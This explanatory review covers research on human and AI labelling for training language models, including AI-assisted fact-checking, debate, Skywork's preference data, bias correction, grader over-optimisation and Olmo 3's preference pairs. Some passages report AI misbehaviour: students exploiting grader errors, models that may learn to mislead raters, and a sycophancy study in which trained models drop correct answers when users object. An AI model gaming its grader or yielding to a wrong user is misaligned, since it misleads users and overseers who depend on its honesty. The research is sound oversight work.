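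An example output from Jain and colleagues shows the advantage of quotes. It concerns whether strawberries supply a significant part of the vitamin C a person needs. The AI's explanation is that adults need 40 mg a day and 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg, but one of the quotes it selected gives a range of 5 to 50 mg per 100 g. The explanation mentions only the number that supports the verdict, so a rater needs to read the quotes to notice the conflict and look further.

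The benefit of evidence is less certain than the harm from verdicts. The benefit had a p-value of 0.023, but if none of the nine kinds of assistance had any effect, at least one would still reach that level about one time in five. Raters' over-reliance on reasoning with verdicts would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001).

Jain and colleagues had warned raters in several places that the AI could be wrong. They also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. With the bonus, unassisted raters did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4% without it), but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. Seeing evidence no longer gave raters a significant advantage over working alone. Raters took longer with every version of the assistance than without help.

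### Why debate made no difference

In the debate condition, raters saw the best output arguing that the sentence was accurate beside the best one arguing that it was not. Debate is meant to let each side expose the other's errors, so that a judge can recognise the truth even if they couldn't find it alone. These raters did slightly worse than unassisted ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. They didn't over-rely on the AI, but they also didn't benefit when one of the two arguments was sound.

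The raters may have ignored the debate, which contained twice as much text as the next longest form of assistance. The AI had never been trained to argue for an assigned side, and the two sides' outputs didn't answer each other, so a rater who found both plausible still had to do the fact-check. In earlier experiments, debate helped mostly when the debaters could see something the judge couldn't, such as the story that a question was about, but these raters could search the web themselves.

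Debate has done better in other studies. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after advice from one AI arguing one side. That is an easier comparison, because one-sided advice can reduce accuracy, which fell from 62.8% to 58.7% when the advice went against a judge's initial belief. Debate also looks good by this standard in the Google DeepMind study, where it avoided the over-reliance that a single full output caused. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also reports a benefit for human judges. The null result is therefore stronger evidence against using two long essays with no rebuttals than against debate in general.

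### Practised raters

The second wave collected too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with more raters. Combining the assisted raters' majority votes with the AI's labels on the sentences where it was confident gave 91.3% accuracy. If the same 280 sentences went to raters, the assisted majority must have been right on about 238 of them, or 85%.

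The evidence may not account for the whole rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The 89.3% came from the first wave, whereas many of the raters who produced the 91.3% had probably done the task before, because the team had opened the experiment to all previous participants to get enough ratings.

A third wave gave a fairer comparison. Raters again worked through all 1,918 sentences, in four versions: without assistance, with evidence, with the reasoning and verdicts, and with the reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. Individual raters without assistance were 82.7% accurate, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 doubtful sentences they were 74.1% accurate, which was higher than evidence-assisted raters in the second wave. Raters probably improved with practice, though weaker raters may also have stopped coming back.

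Evidence made no significant difference for these raters. When their majority votes were combined with the AI's confident labels, accuracy was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence. The fullest assistance, which included reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, and combined accuracy was 88.9%. Using higher thresholds did not overcome this disadvantage.

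So routing still helped after the raters changed, but assistance did not. A developer with a fixed budget might do better to train raters and let them search for themselves, or at least to test an assistant again whenever the raters improve. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also an old model now, and people would outperform a stronger one on fewer sentences.

### A newer model and more tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by Jain, shows some of the difficulty. The study tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 crowdworkers on questions from nine sources, including science exams, long stories and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. Excluding one source on which the AI was nearly perfect, the AI scored 68.9% and the crowd's majority vote scored 49.9%. Routing each question to the AI or the crowd based on confidence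 raised the score to 69.3%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing could have improved on the AI's accuracy by at most 8.9 percentage points. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. On the three deception datasets, it was unrelated to whether the AI was right, so using it to route questions to people would have been no better than choosing at random. This is a problem for oversight because developers would particularly want a person to step in when deception is involved.

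Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where its confidence was lowest. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points where the AI was wrong. The researchers interpret this as over-reliance. It isn't over-reliance by the fact-checking study's measure, because people did no worse than they would have done alone, but the suggestions did little to help them catch the AI's errors.

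In another test, the AI split each question into parts and gave people the parts it was unsure of. This helped with long stories but not with deception. For a conversation about gardening, the AI wrote sub-questions about gardening, so nobody was asked to consider whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

Assistance can work better on a narrower task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines the review of cases in which a court may rule against a party who has not responded. Unassisted reviewers were less accurate than the AI on every legal requirement. When they saw its recommendations, they caught most of its mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than over-reliance hurt them. On most requirements, assisted reviewers did better than the AI alone. A defined list of requirements probably helps because reviewers know what to verify.

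### From facts to preferences

A fact-check label can form only part of a preference label. Jain and colleagues chose single sentences because reliable reference answers were easier to get for them than for whole replies. If each sentence label is right 89.3% of the time and errors are independent, the labels for a ten-sentence reply are all correct 32% of the time, compared with 27% for the AI alone. A rater choosing between two such replies must also decide how much a wrong date matters compared with a clearer explanation. The rater can use quotes from the web to settle the date, but there is no obvious equivalent evidence for how much the error matters.

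Preference data also lack the reference answers that made over-reliance visible. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied another task without reference answers, in which 410 crowdworkers tagged quotes from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. When annotators worked alone, their majority labels included 40% of GPT-4's tags. When they saw those tags as suggestions, their majority labels included 81–87% of them. The share of GPT-4's tags on which all five annotators agreed rose from 8% to as much as 38%. Developers often treat agreement as a sign of good data, but here it rose because the annotators had all seen the same suggestions.

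GPT-4's tags may have been better than the annotators' own, but without correct answers there is no way to tell whether the annotators learned from its suggestions or were merely persuaded by them. Scoring GPT-4 against the assisted labels is circular, because its own suggestions influenced those labels. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 against the assisted labels and 0.47 against the unassisted ones. The annotators felt more confident with assistance but worked no faster.

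Before adopting an assistant, developers can run a small experiment in which some raters label the same pairs without it. Comparing the labels would show how much the assistant changes raters' preferences, but not whether it improves them. McAleese and colleagues' method of planting known faults can also reveal errors, since a rater who prefers the damaged answer has made a definite mistake. The method works for bugs and false statements but not for matters of taste. Even for code, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better unless they had a description of a known bug to refer to.

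Confidence also means something different for preferences. If an AI's verdicts on a factual sentence split 20 to 13, the AI is probably missing something that a person could look up. A similar split on two chatty answers may accurately predict how people would divide. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates ignorance, which more human labels can reduce, from real disagreement, which they can't. Asking the model how sure it is doesn't separate the two. In one test, an LLM judge had to predict the rolls of possibly loaded dice. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when it had no information about a die and 0.4 when it had a weak hint, though its predictions were about equally wrong in both cases. Routing is still possible for preference pairs, and *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes a version that guarantees a rate of agreement with people, which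 is a different target from correctness.

The study may differ most from real preference labelling in its raters. Developers who pay for preference data on medicine or advanced code use specialists, who resemble the practised raters of the third wave more than the less experienced ones of the first two. Specialists might gain nothing from quotes they could have found themselves. But a 40-page proof or a large program is too hard for even a specialist to check unaided, and neither Jain and colleagues nor McAleese and colleagues tested anything of that length. Neither team trained an assistant on the resulting labels, so how one or two points of label accuracy would affect a finished model is unknown. The answers they checked were also not written to deceive these particular raters, whereas a model trained on people's approval may learn to mislead them.

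## Small human-checked sets that steer large AI-labelled sets

When developers send doubtful items to people, as in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, each human label settles only one item. Developers can get more from human labels by showing them as examples to an AI that is labelling similar items, or by using a few hundred of them to estimate how far off the AI's labels are in general.

### Forty million pairs, fewer than twenty annotators

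In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) set out to clean up public preference data. Their team at Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 sources. Language models had written at least part of the text in over 99% of the pairs, and most of the labels didn't come from people either. Every pair already had a label, so the team had to decide which labels to trust.

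The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Language models wrote notes on each pair, including the type of task, whether it had an objectively right answer, what a good answer should contain and how to judge that pair. For some of the pairs, annotators then chose the better answer using the notes, a search engine and other language models, but they were not allowed to leave the decision to a model. The team calls these human decisions gold labels.

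In each round, the team trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the gold ones. It then fetched new pairs that resembled the gold pairs, taking more where the reward model had done badly. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice, the number of new pairs fetched is

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

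A gold pair that the reward model got wrong brings in eight similar pairs. A gold pair that it got right brings in four if the model's probability was 0.6 and one if it was 0.9.

Several language models then labelled the new pairs. The prompt for each pair included up to eight similar pairs with their gold labels. The team ran each model several times, took its most common answer, and combined the answers across models. If the reward model scores a long piece of code with a bug above a short correct one, the next round adds eight more pairs like it, and the prompts for labelling them can include the human label for the first pair.

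The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs and used no new human labels. The team kept a pair if its existing label agreed with the best reward model from the first stage. If it didn't, language models judged the pair again, with gold examples in the prompt as before. The team also trained a separate reward model on gold labels alone. As a further check, it kept pairs whose labels agreed with this gold reward model and with either the other reward model or the language models. In total, the team kept 26 million pairs and filtered out 14 million.

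Liu and colleagues say that people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, or at most 1.9% of the 26 million. The real share may be much smaller. Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, which is less than 0.5% of the pairs. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference, though some of the public pairs already had human labels. At the reported cost of $0.10 to $0.70 a label, 100,000 labels would cost $10,000 to $70,000.

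Each Skywork label took between ten seconds and five minutes, less than the 419 seconds that CH-Wang and colleagues measured. This was partly because language models had often checked the answers in advance and the annotator only read them over. Fact-checkers at Google DeepMind over-relied on the AI in this sort of arrangement, but the Skywork team did not test for over-reliance.

### What the human labels contributed

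The largest of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion, averaged 73.8. The new model agreed with people on 81% of an internal set of comparisons, against 74% for GPT-4o. When the team used the new model for reinforcement learning on a small Llama model, the average score on four chat benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 40.9. With the better of two older reward models, it rose to 34.4.

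In an earlier 16-million-pair version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the team's initial reward model. Training on about 290,000 checked pairs was enough to produce a reward model that beat the 70-billion-parameter model.

The team tested whether the human labels mattered by repeating the first stage with the same pairs, but letting only language models and the reward model check them. In one version the team dropped the pairs that failed the check, and in the other it reversed their labels and kept them for training. The table gives average benchmark scores after eight rounds.

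| How the labels were checked | Failed pairs dropped | Failed pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 72.2 | – |
| By AI only | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| By people, and by AI with human examples | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The second column of scores tests how well each check found wrong labels, because reversing a label helps only if the label was wrong. Reversing the rejected labels added 4 points with human guidance and 0.3 without it. The AI-only check was presumably rejecting many correct labels along with the wrong ones.

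The order was the same within the first round, where checking by language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points and human checking improved it by 2.3. Adding similar human-labelled examples to the language models' prompts improved it by 0.9 points, less than direct human checking, but cost much less per pair.

In another experiment, however, Liu and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from people working with AI and search tools. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points with the AI-written notes, and 3.2 with the notes, search engines and language models. The three sets of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points to begin with, so the 0.4-point gain may not be real. The experiment also can't separate the contribution of the annotators' judgement from that of the models they consulted.

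The team also had different labellers redo pairs that already had gold labels. Language models alone matched the gold label on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance and retrieved examples, they matched 93% and 84%, compared with 81% and 76% for people without AI tools. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people without tools, because the annotators who made the gold labels had used AI tools.

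People checked a random sample of the two reward models' decisions from the second stage. They agreed with the label on 86% of the kept pairs and with the reversal on 92% of the reversed pairs. They therefore disputed the label on about one kept pair in seven, which is not far from the rate at which annotators without tools disputed the gold labels. Some of this is probably ordinary disagreement. When two older reward models made the decisions together, people agreed with only 71% of the kept labels and 60% of the reversals.

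The dataset contains less of this disagreement than real users would show. Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on, which would have removed many disputes over length and style like those Zhang and colleagues found in other datasets. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss minority preferences. Benchmarks also tend to contain pairs with a clear winner, so they barely test how the reward model handles less clear pairs.

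AI-only checking may also have failed because the judges were weak. Most of the language models in the early rounds date from 2024 and early 2025, and the team could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models throughout. The team also tested all the models it had used, including later ones with web search, as a combined judge, which averaged 86.0 on the benchmarks. This matched the 8-billion-parameter reward model but fell short of the 88.6 scored by a version also trained on reversed pairs. The combined judge was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones but worse on most of the benchmarks that involve taste. Human guidance may therefore matter less for mathematics and code today than it did in 2025, but nobody has rerun the comparison with current models.

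### Choosing which pairs people see

Skywork's method needs some human labels before it can find the reward model's mistakes. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for likely mistakes without any. A language model labels the whole dataset, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They then score each pair by the gap

$$\Delta = r(\text{answer the AI chose}) - r(\text{answer the AI rejected})$$

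and rank the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest. A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern the reward model learned from the other labels. A negative gap means that the reward model disagrees with a label it was trained on.

Suppose the ranked gaps begin to level off at +2, so the method treats +2 as the edge of the reliable region. It accepts the AI labels above +2. It reverses those below −2 without human review, because these pairs contradict the general pattern so strongly. People label pairs starting just above −2 and work upwards. The researchers then retrain the reward model on the human labels and the reliable AI labels, and repeat the process. Xu and colleagues report that, on two public datasets, this matched full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work. Models trained on the resulting labels did better than models trained only on human labels, perhaps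 because the process removed some of the noise in single human labels.

*Hybrid Preferences*, by Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024), sends people the pairs where a human label would probably improve the reward model, whereas *RLTHF* sends them the pairs where the AI is probably wrong. The two selections can differ because an AI's mistake on a hopelessly ambiguous pair may not be worth correcting. The researchers took about 10,000 pairs that had both human and AI labels and trained many reward models on different mixtures of the two. They used the results to build a second model, which predicts from the features of the pairs how good a reward model each mixture would produce. For a new dataset, they choose the mixture with the best predicted result. Human labels were most useful on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns.

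The first rule can accept wrong labels when the AI has a consistent bias. If the AI always favours longer answers, the reward model learns to favour them too, so a wrong label in favour of a long answer gets a large positive gap and the method accepts it. Xu and colleagues do have the user check a sample of the most reliable-looking pairs, less than 0.1% of the data. That should reveal an AI that applies the wrong criteria, but it would probably miss one that labels most pairs correctly and slightly favours longer answers.

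### Measuring a bias and subtracting it

A consistent bias is fairly easy to measure if people label some pairs chosen at random. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer model A's answers to model B's. An AI judge compares 10,000 pairs of answers and picks A in 70% of them. People label 500 of the same pairs. On those 500, the AI picks A in 68% and people do in 60%. The AI picks A 8 percentage points more often than people do, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 8 = 62%.

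In general, with AI labels $\hat z$ on $N$ pairs and human labels $z$ on $n$ of them, each 1 for A and 0 for B, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat z_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (\hat z_j - z_j)$$

Simply mixing the two kinds of label would leave nearly all of the bias in place. If the developer replaced the AI's labels with the human ones on the 500 pairs, the total would fall only from 7,000 votes for A to 6,960, or 69.6%.

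The developer could also ignore the AI labels and use the human figure of 60%, which is also unbiased but, with 500 labels, has a standard error of 2.2 points. The corrected estimate becomes less precise as the AI and people disagree on more individual pairs. If they disagree on 12% of pairs, its standard error is about 1.6 points. At 22%, the rate at which the AI labeller in Lee and colleagues' study disagreed with human choices on summaries, the error is 2.1 points, which is hardly an improvement. At 30% it is 2.5 points, and the developer would have done better without the AI. The correction removes the bias in every case, but the AI has to be fairly accurate before its 10,000 labels add much to the 500 human ones.

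This assumes that the 500 pairs are a random sample of the 10,000. If people had instead labelled pairs chosen by a routing rule, the AI's bias on those pairs might be 20 points, and subtracting 20 would give 50%, which is much too low. A developer who routes hard pairs to people therefore has to reserve some of the human labelling for random pairs, or at least know each pair's chance of selection and weight the labels accordingly. The correction also treats the human labels as the truth, so if raters share a preference for long answers, the corrected figure will include that preference.

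Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, trace this kind of correction to survey sampling in the 1970s and apply it to training. Instead of a percentage, they correct the loss used in direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\hat z_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\big[\ell(\hat z_j) - \ell(z_j)\big]$$

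Here $\ell(z)$ is the loss on a pair when its label is $z$. If the AI and the person agree, the bracket is zero. If they disagree, the formula subtracts the loss for the AI's choice and adds the loss for the person's. With 10,000 AI labels and 500 human ones, each disagreement counts 20 times as much as an ordinary pair, because it stands for similar mistakes that nobody checked. The same weight applies when a careless human label causes the disagreement.

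The weight $w_j$ relaxes the assumption of random sampling. Developers often take human labels from an older public dataset, whose answers differ from those the AI is labelling. The weight is the probability of both answers under the model that wrote the AI-labelled pairs, divided by their probability under the source of the human-labelled ones. If the first probability is twice the second, the pair counts double. Reweighting can't help with kinds of answer that are absent from the older dataset.

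Xia and colleagues added a known bias to AI judges and tested the method on them. The judges agreed with the correct labels on 63–67% of pairs. One fifth of the data had correct labels. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat a fixed set of comparison answers.

| Task and bias of the judge | Labels simply mixed | Corrected | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, prefers the first answer | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
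| Summaries, prefers the longer answer | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue, prefers answers like its own | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed 29% to 55% of the gap to training on correct labels alone. The dialogue result is weak because each figure has a margin of error of about 1.9 points. The weights made little difference. For summaries, setting them all to 1 gave 74.0% instead of 74.6%. With correct labels on 5% of the summaries, the correction still gained 2.4 points when scored by the judge that had supplied those labels, but only 0.4 when scored by another.

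No people took part in these experiments. A sentiment model supplied the correct labels for film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so for the other two tasks, where it also judged the results. Human labels would be noisier, and the formula gives that noise extra weight.

### Training against a grader until it stops helping

A correction measured at the start of training may not hold later. As the student's answers change, more and more of them score well because of the grader's mistakes, which leads to over-optimisation.

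Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, give an approximate formula for when it begins. Let $A$ be the grader's score for an answer minus its average score for answers to the same prompt, and $R$ the score that an expert would give. One step of training, of size $\eta$, then changes the expert's average score by about

$$\Delta J \approx \eta \, \mathbb{E}[R \times A]$$

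Suppose the student writes two stories and the grader gives them 70 and 50, so that $A$ is +10 and −10. If the expert would give them 60 and 40, the average product is (600 − 400)/2 = 100, and training improves the stories. Later the student may have found a trick that earns high scores from the grader, so that the expert would give the first story 40 and the second 60. The average product is now −100, and the grader's scores keep rising while the stories get worse. In practice, the formula often predicted improvement when the expert's scores were falling, perhaps because stories can suddenly become incoherent or too long.

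Ye and Benton's remedy is to train against a cheap grader until the expert's scores begin to fall, then collect new written feedback from the expert, use it to improve the grader, and resume training. They tested this with two student models. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an AI safety research project. Each student's grader was a copy of the same model. Stronger models took the place of human experts, with Claude Opus 4.1 judging the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judging the plans. They wrote a detailed critique of each answer and scored it out of 100.

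The main measure is the performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{direct}} - S_{\text{start}}}$$

where each $S$ is an average score from the expert and $S_{\text{direct}}$ is what the student reaches when the expert grades every answer during training. That took on the order of 100,000 expert grades. It raised the stories by 39 points and the research plans by 18, so a PGR of 35% means about 14 points for stories and 6 for plans.

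| Student | Grader | Gap recovered | Expert samples compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, stories | Original | 8% | only to decide when to stop |
| Qwen3-8B, stories | Improved by prompting | up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
| Qwen3-8B, stories | Fine-tuned, less feedback | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer |
| Qwen3-8B, stories | Fine-tuned, more feedback | 100% | 3 times fewer |
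| Haiku 4.5, plans | Original | 39% | only to decide when to stop |
| Haiku 4.5, plans | Improved by prompting | about 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Haiku 4.5, plans | Fine-tuned | 100% | 10 times fewer |

In the prompting version, the expert model turned ten graded answers into a rubric for the grader. For stories, the researchers generated 20 rubrics, tested them on 800 stories that the expert had also graded, and averaged the scores from the best three. After every 50 steps of training, the expert graded another 100 stories to check whether quality had fallen. Most of the expert's work was therefore used to test the grader and the student, and very little to write the rubrics.

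Prompting helped Qwen3-8B, but nearly all of the gain came from the first update. For Haiku 4.5, prompting did no better than the original grader. A rubric may contain little information that a more capable model lacks.

Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's critiques worked much better, but it needed thousands of them to start. With only a few, the grader agreed with the expert less than it had before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned graders were robust enough that the researchers updated them on a fixed schedule instead of watching for over-optimisation. The written critiques were essential. A grader trained only on the expert's scores, with as much data as the best version, began to fail within 200 steps of every update. Training on the critiques alone worked as well as training on both.

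Fresh feedback also mattered. Ye and Benton used the grader from each round to train a new student from the beginning. Graders from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first-round grader, which had been given only the untrained student's stories, did not. A grader apparently needs examples of the kinds of answer that training produces before it can judge them reliably.

These savings may not carry over to human experts. The story run with the fewest expert samples still used about 3,000. If a person needed 20 minutes to read and critique each story, that would take 1,000 hours, or half a working year, for a third of the possible gain. Human experts would also differ in taste, whereas Opus 4.1 applied the same taste throughout, even though its scores for the same story varied by 4 or 5 points. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

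### Whether the expert can be imitated

It is also unclear whether an AI can judge research plans in the first place. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a similar ability by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. The other models scored from about 41% upwards, too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. They included Claude Opus 4.5, which was the expert on research plans in Ye and Benton's experiment. That experiment shows that a smaller model can learn Opus 4.5's judgement from limited feedback, but it gives no evidence that researchers would agree with that judgement. The two tasks differ somewhat, since it is easier to check whether a plan for one experiment is missing details than to judge whether a proposal is important.

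Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. To produce the human labels, ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher with the two in the other pair. Before discussion, agreement on proposals for the same question was 53%, hardly better than chance. After discussion, it was 49% over all judgements but 68% where a researcher reported strong confidence, so discussion helped only when combined with keeping just the high-confidence judgements.

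The benchmark keeps the 92 pairs that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. The 77% estimate comes from 85 of them. A stricter comparison, limited to pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% on 50 pairs. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. The gap between 60% and 77% is harder to explain by chance.

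Some of the models' mistakes came from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although the instructions told them not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals had answered the same question. On pairs from different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences, much as Skywork did with gold labels, helped some models and not others. The models' explanations suggest that the results were mixed because the models often learned which techniques a particular researcher liked instead of what made a proposal good.

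Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance on this task, although Baig and colleagues place them at the frontier on general benchmarks for AI agents.

Correcting an AI judge with a small human sample would take a lot of researchers' time here. On the schedule that Baig and colleagues describe, rating and discussion took about 90 hours, or roughly an hour for each pair in the benchmark, compared with at most five minutes for Skywork's annotators. The 92 pairs are also far from a random sample. The filter selected the clearest cases, so a bias measured on them might not apply to the others. A random sample would include the proposals on which researchers agreed about half the time, and on those they have hardly any shared preference that could be used to correct the AI.

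## Olmo 3: preference data made without human labels

The Skywork team used a small number of human labels to guide a much larger number of AI ones. The Allen Institute for AI used no human labels for the preference pairs of Olmo 3, the family of models it released in late 2025. For about half the pairs, no AI model compared the answers either. Training on these pairs raised benchmark scores, but outside researchers later found that it also made the 7-billion-parameter chat model much more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

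### Preferring the stronger model's answer

The team made about half the pairs by delta learning. In this method, a strong model and a weak one answer the same prompt. The strong model's answer counts as chosen and the weak one's as rejected. For the chat model, the strong model was Qwen3-32B and the weak one was Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters.

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on top of Mount Everest. Qwen3-32B answers about 70 °C and explains that the air pressure is low, while Qwen3-0.6B answers 100 °C. Qwen3-32B's answer becomes the chosen one without anyone comparing the two, and it would still be chosen if Qwen3-32B had made the mistake instead.

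Ettinger and colleagues tested the idea that a student can learn from the difference between two answers even when neither is worth copying. They used an early 7B version of Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks after SFT. Further SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers lowered the average to 64.5, but using DPO instead, with the same kind of answers paired with Qwen3-0.6B's, raised it to 72.9. By contrast, Sharma, Keh and colleagues found that preference data added little after a student had copied a strong teacher. The Olmo team suspects that its student had already trained on better examples than Qwen3-32B's answers and so had nothing left to gain by copying them.

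Delta learning supplied 125,000 of the preference pairs for the 7B chat model, and an LLM judge, GPT-4.1, supplied another 125,000. For each judged pair, four models from a pool of more than 20 answered the prompt, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. Two of the four models always came from a list of seven weaker ones.

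The last 10,000 pairs are multi-turn conversations in which a model wrote the user's messages. The two versions of each conversation differ only in the final answer, and the chosen answer is again the stronger model's.

Strong models also tend to write longer answers. Before filtering, the chosen answer in a fifth of the delta pairs was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. The team therefore removed chat and multi-turn pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens.

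### One pair through the DPO loss

Given any reward $r$ and the RLHF penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (here the SFT model), the best possible model $\pi$ satisfies

$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt and the bracket is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. DPO uses this equation in reverse, treating the log-ratio of the model in training as its reward. Putting that reward into the Bradley–Terry formula removes $c(x)$, because both answers in a pair have the same prompt. This is why DPO needs no separate reward model. The Olmo team also divides each log-ratio by the answer's length in tokens:

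$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ is 5.

Before training, the student is identical to the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the chosen answer about Everest has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 50. Some training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3. These changes are +0.02 and −0.06 per token, or +0.10 and −0.30 after multiplying by 5. The gap is 0.40, so $\sigma$ is 0.60 and the loss is 0.51.

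The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so it would also be 0.51 if both answers had become less likely, the chosen one by 0.02 per token and the rejected one by 0.10. In a delta pair, the label records only which model wrote which answer. The student can therefore lower its loss by favouring any trait that makes an answer look more like Qwen3-32B's than Qwen3-0.6B's. Being right about boiling water is one such trait, but the two models differ in many other ways.

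### Why the team mixed two kinds of pair

The team compared several sources of pairs on a development version of the 7B chat model. The table gives the average score on nine benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous model, Olmo 2 | 55.5 |
| Judged pairs from newer models | 55.4 |
| The same, always including weak models | 56.3 |
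| The same, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Delta pairs | 57.6 |
| Delta pairs and judged pairs | 60.4 |

Ettinger and colleagues used better models and a better judge than for Olmo 2, but at first this brought no improvement. They think this was because both answers in a pair were now usually good, so the student had little contrast to learn from. Results improved when they deliberately made the rejected answers worse.

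The team used both kinds of pairs because delta pairs helped more with mathematics and judged pairs helped more with following precise instructions. But about two thirds of the mixture's advantage over delta pairs alone comes from one benchmark, a set of reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. The average gain on the other eight benchmarks was about one point.

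None of the nine benchmarks tests whether a model keeps to a correct answer when a user disputes it.

### Giving way to a user who is wrong

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of the truth. It can come from training on users' ratings, but no user rated the preference pairs for Olmo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) studies how one form of sycophancy arises during training.

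They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly. After the correct answer, the user objects in one of 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The model then has to answer again with a single letter. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which it switches to a wrong answer, averaged over the 11 objections. The table shows the rate for versions of the Olmo 3 7B chat model.

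| Training | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.5% |
| SFT, then DPO on all pairs | 31.6% |
| SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning (the released model) | 33.0% |
| SFT, then DPO on judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| SFT, then DPO on delta pairs only | 38.1% |
| SFT, then DPO on delta pairs with the labels swapped | 0.6% |

DPO more than doubled the rate, which rose for every objection except one that didn't work at any of these stages. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded things like correct mathematics and working code, left the rate almost unchanged. For chat, the rewards came from Qwen3-32B, acting as a judge. The same model had written the chosen answers in the delta pairs.

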